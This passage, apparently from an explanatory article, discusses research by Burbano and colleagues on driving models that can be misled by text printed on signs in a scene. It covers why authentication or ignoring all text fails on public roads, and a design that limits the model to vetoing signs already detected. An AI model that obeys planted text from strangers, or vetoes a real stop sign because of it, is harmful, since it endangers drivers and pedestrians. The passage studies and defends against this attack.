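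Both models date from 2024, are much weaker than those available now, and had no special training for driving, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The underlying difficulty may last longer, because a car has to obey some text from strangers. Burbano and colleagues give the example of workers who direct traffic around a construction site with handheld signs. Requiring authentication works in a home, where a device can know everybody it should obey, but not on a public street. Removing all text from the image would make the car ignore the workers too. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation, and they leave the testing of defences to later work.

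A carmaker could reduce the risk by allowing the model only to veto signs that the detector has already reported. Printed text then could not make the car follow a new instruction. A caption beside a false sign might stop the model from vetoing it, but the car would be no worse off than it is today. The more serious risk is text that causes the model to veto a genuine stop sign, because the car would then miss a sign that its detector had read correctly.
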